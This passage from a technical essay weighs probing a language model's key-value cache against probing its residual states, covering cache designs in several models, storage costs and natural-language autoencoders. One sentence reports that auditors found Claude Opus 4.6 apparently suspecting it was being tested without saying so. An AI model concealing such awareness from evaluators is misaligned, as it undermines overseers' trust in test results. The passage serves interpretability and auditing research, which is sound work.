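Of these, only Qwen3.8-27B would allow the study as described. Its cache works out to 1,024 numbers for keys and 1,024 for values in each attention layer, the same as in Qwen3-8B.

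In the usual compressed design, the short cached vector contains everything in the value and in the content part of the key, so it is the natural vector to compare with the residual state. The DeepSeek-V4 models also merge the entries of neighbouring tokens into a weighted sum that serves as both key and value (DeepSeek, 2026). According to *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU–GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026), some layers store one entry for every 4 tokens and others one for every 128. The model also stores the most recent tokens unmerged, so a comma has its own entry only while it is among them. The rotation applies to the last 64 numbers of each entry, so both keys and values depend on position.

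DeepSeek-V4 keeps several residual streams in parallel and mixes them into one input for each layer. The right residual state to compare with the cached entry is this mixed input after normalisation.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash restricts which judgements can reach its long-range cache. It computes the long-range entries for its upper 20 layers from the state after layer 20, not from each layer's own state (DeepSeek, 2026), so anything the model works out in the upper half can enter only the short windows of recent tokens. Judgements that form as late as those of the judge models discussed earlier would miss the long-range cache, though a model trained with this design may learn to form them sooner. The model also stores these entries at 4 bits per number, which reduces the long-range cache to 890 bytes per token, but such coarse rounding might erase a weak signal.

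Many layers in hybrid models store nothing for individual tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 69 layers of linear attention, as Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, explains. In the simplest form of linear attention, each head adds every token to a running matrix,

$$S_i = \sum_{j \le i} k_j^\top v_j, \qquad q_i S_i = \sum_{j \le i} (q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j.$$

Kimi's version also lets old content fade. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that its matrix has 128 rows and 128 columns per head. That is as many numbers as the keys and values of 64 tokens, however long the text is. A probe could read the whole matrix, but nobody can recover from it what a particular comma contributed to a long text. The per-token keys and values exist only during the forward pass. Kimi K3 is simpler to probe in one way, because it has no rotary encoding to undo.

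Sliding windows have a similar effect on long texts. In Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B, 39 of 52 layers keep only the last 2,048 tokens, so the beginning of a long report is kept only in the other 13, which don't rotate their keys. In Gemma 4 12B, the layers that attend to the whole text use the same vectors as keys and values, so the two can't be compared in those layers.

### Is the cache worth reading?

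The practical argument for keys and values is that the model has already stored them. Someone who thinks of a new question after the model has processed a long document can train a probe and apply it to the existing cache without rerunning the model on the document.

A probe on residual states can run while the model reads the text. In Qwen3-8B, it takes 4,096 multiplications per token and layer, a negligible addition to the model's own computation. Only the score needs to be stored, which takes a few bytes, compared with about 1.5 GB for the cache of a 10,000-token document. Anyone who knows the question in advance and can modify the software has little reason to prefer the cache, unless probes on values turn out to need far fewer labels.

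If the question comes later, the choice is what to store. A state in Qwen3-8B takes 8 KiB per layer and token, while a key and value together take 4 KiB, so keeping the states of every layer would take twice as much memory as the cache. *AnchorKV* calculates that this ratio ranges from 0.5 in Qwen3-0.6B to 3.5 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. For Qwen3-8B, storing the state at every second layer takes as much memory as the cache, and storing it at every third takes less. The model can recompute the missing states by running the layers in between.

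Qasim and colleagues keep a single state per token, which for Gemma 3 4B takes 5 KB instead of 136 KB. But to rebuild the keys and values of every layer, that state has to come from before the first layer, where it is just the token's embedding. The text itself would serve the same purpose and take far less space, so for short texts it is probably simplest to keep the text and run the model again.

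The cache is most useful to a service that already stores the caches of long documents for reuse, but even such a service may not keep every entry. DeepSeek, for example, does not permanently store the window entries of V4.1-Flash. It recomputes them approximately from the most recent tokens, so a later reader would find only the compressed long-range entries.

### Tools that describe states in words

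Residual states also have better software support. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains language models in pairs. One model describes a residual state from a middle-to-late layer in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the state from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so neither model needs labels for sentiment or truth. At Anthropic, these tools helped auditors find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to suspect that it was being tested but did not say so.

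A description usually gets the theme right but can get details wrong, such as including a king who isn't in the text. The reconstructions capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the states, so the description could miss a judgement that accounts for very little of that variation.

These tools cannot read keys or values without new training, because keys and values differ from residual states in size and coordinates. A description of the residual state may also not apply to the value, because $W_V$ may have removed the information it mentions. A version trained to reconstruct values could show what information remains, as long as its second model sees only the description.
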